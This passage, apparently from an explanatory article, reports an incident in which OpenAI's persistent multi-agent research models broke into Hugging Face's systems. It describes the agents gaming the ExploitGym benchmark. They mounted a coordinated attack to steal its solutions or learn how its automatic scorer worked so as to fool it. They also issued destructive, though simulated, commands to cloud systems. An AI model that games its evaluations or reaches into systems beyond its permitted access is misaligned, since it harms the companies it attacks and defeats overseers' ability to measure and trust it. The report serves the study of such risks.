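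Training may matter as much as general ability here. The research model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Training models to finish long projects in teams will tend to give them the skills that a large intrusion needs.

Persistence helped the agents, but it also led them to look for ways to cheat when they couldn't solve a task. A person given an impossible task will usually say so after a while. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which are probably impossible. These tasks make up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were thus almost 50 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the others.

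The agents' persistence made up for many poor choices. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed or produced nothing useful. The company's own AI-based monitoring noticed the intrusion. The agents did show some restraint. A Hugging Face employee pointed out that they only simulated the destructive commands they issued to the company's cloud systems.

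The agents' most revealing mistake was that hundreds of them joined an elaborate attack to get around a check that probably didn't exist. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer for any of their tasks, but they held it back because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.
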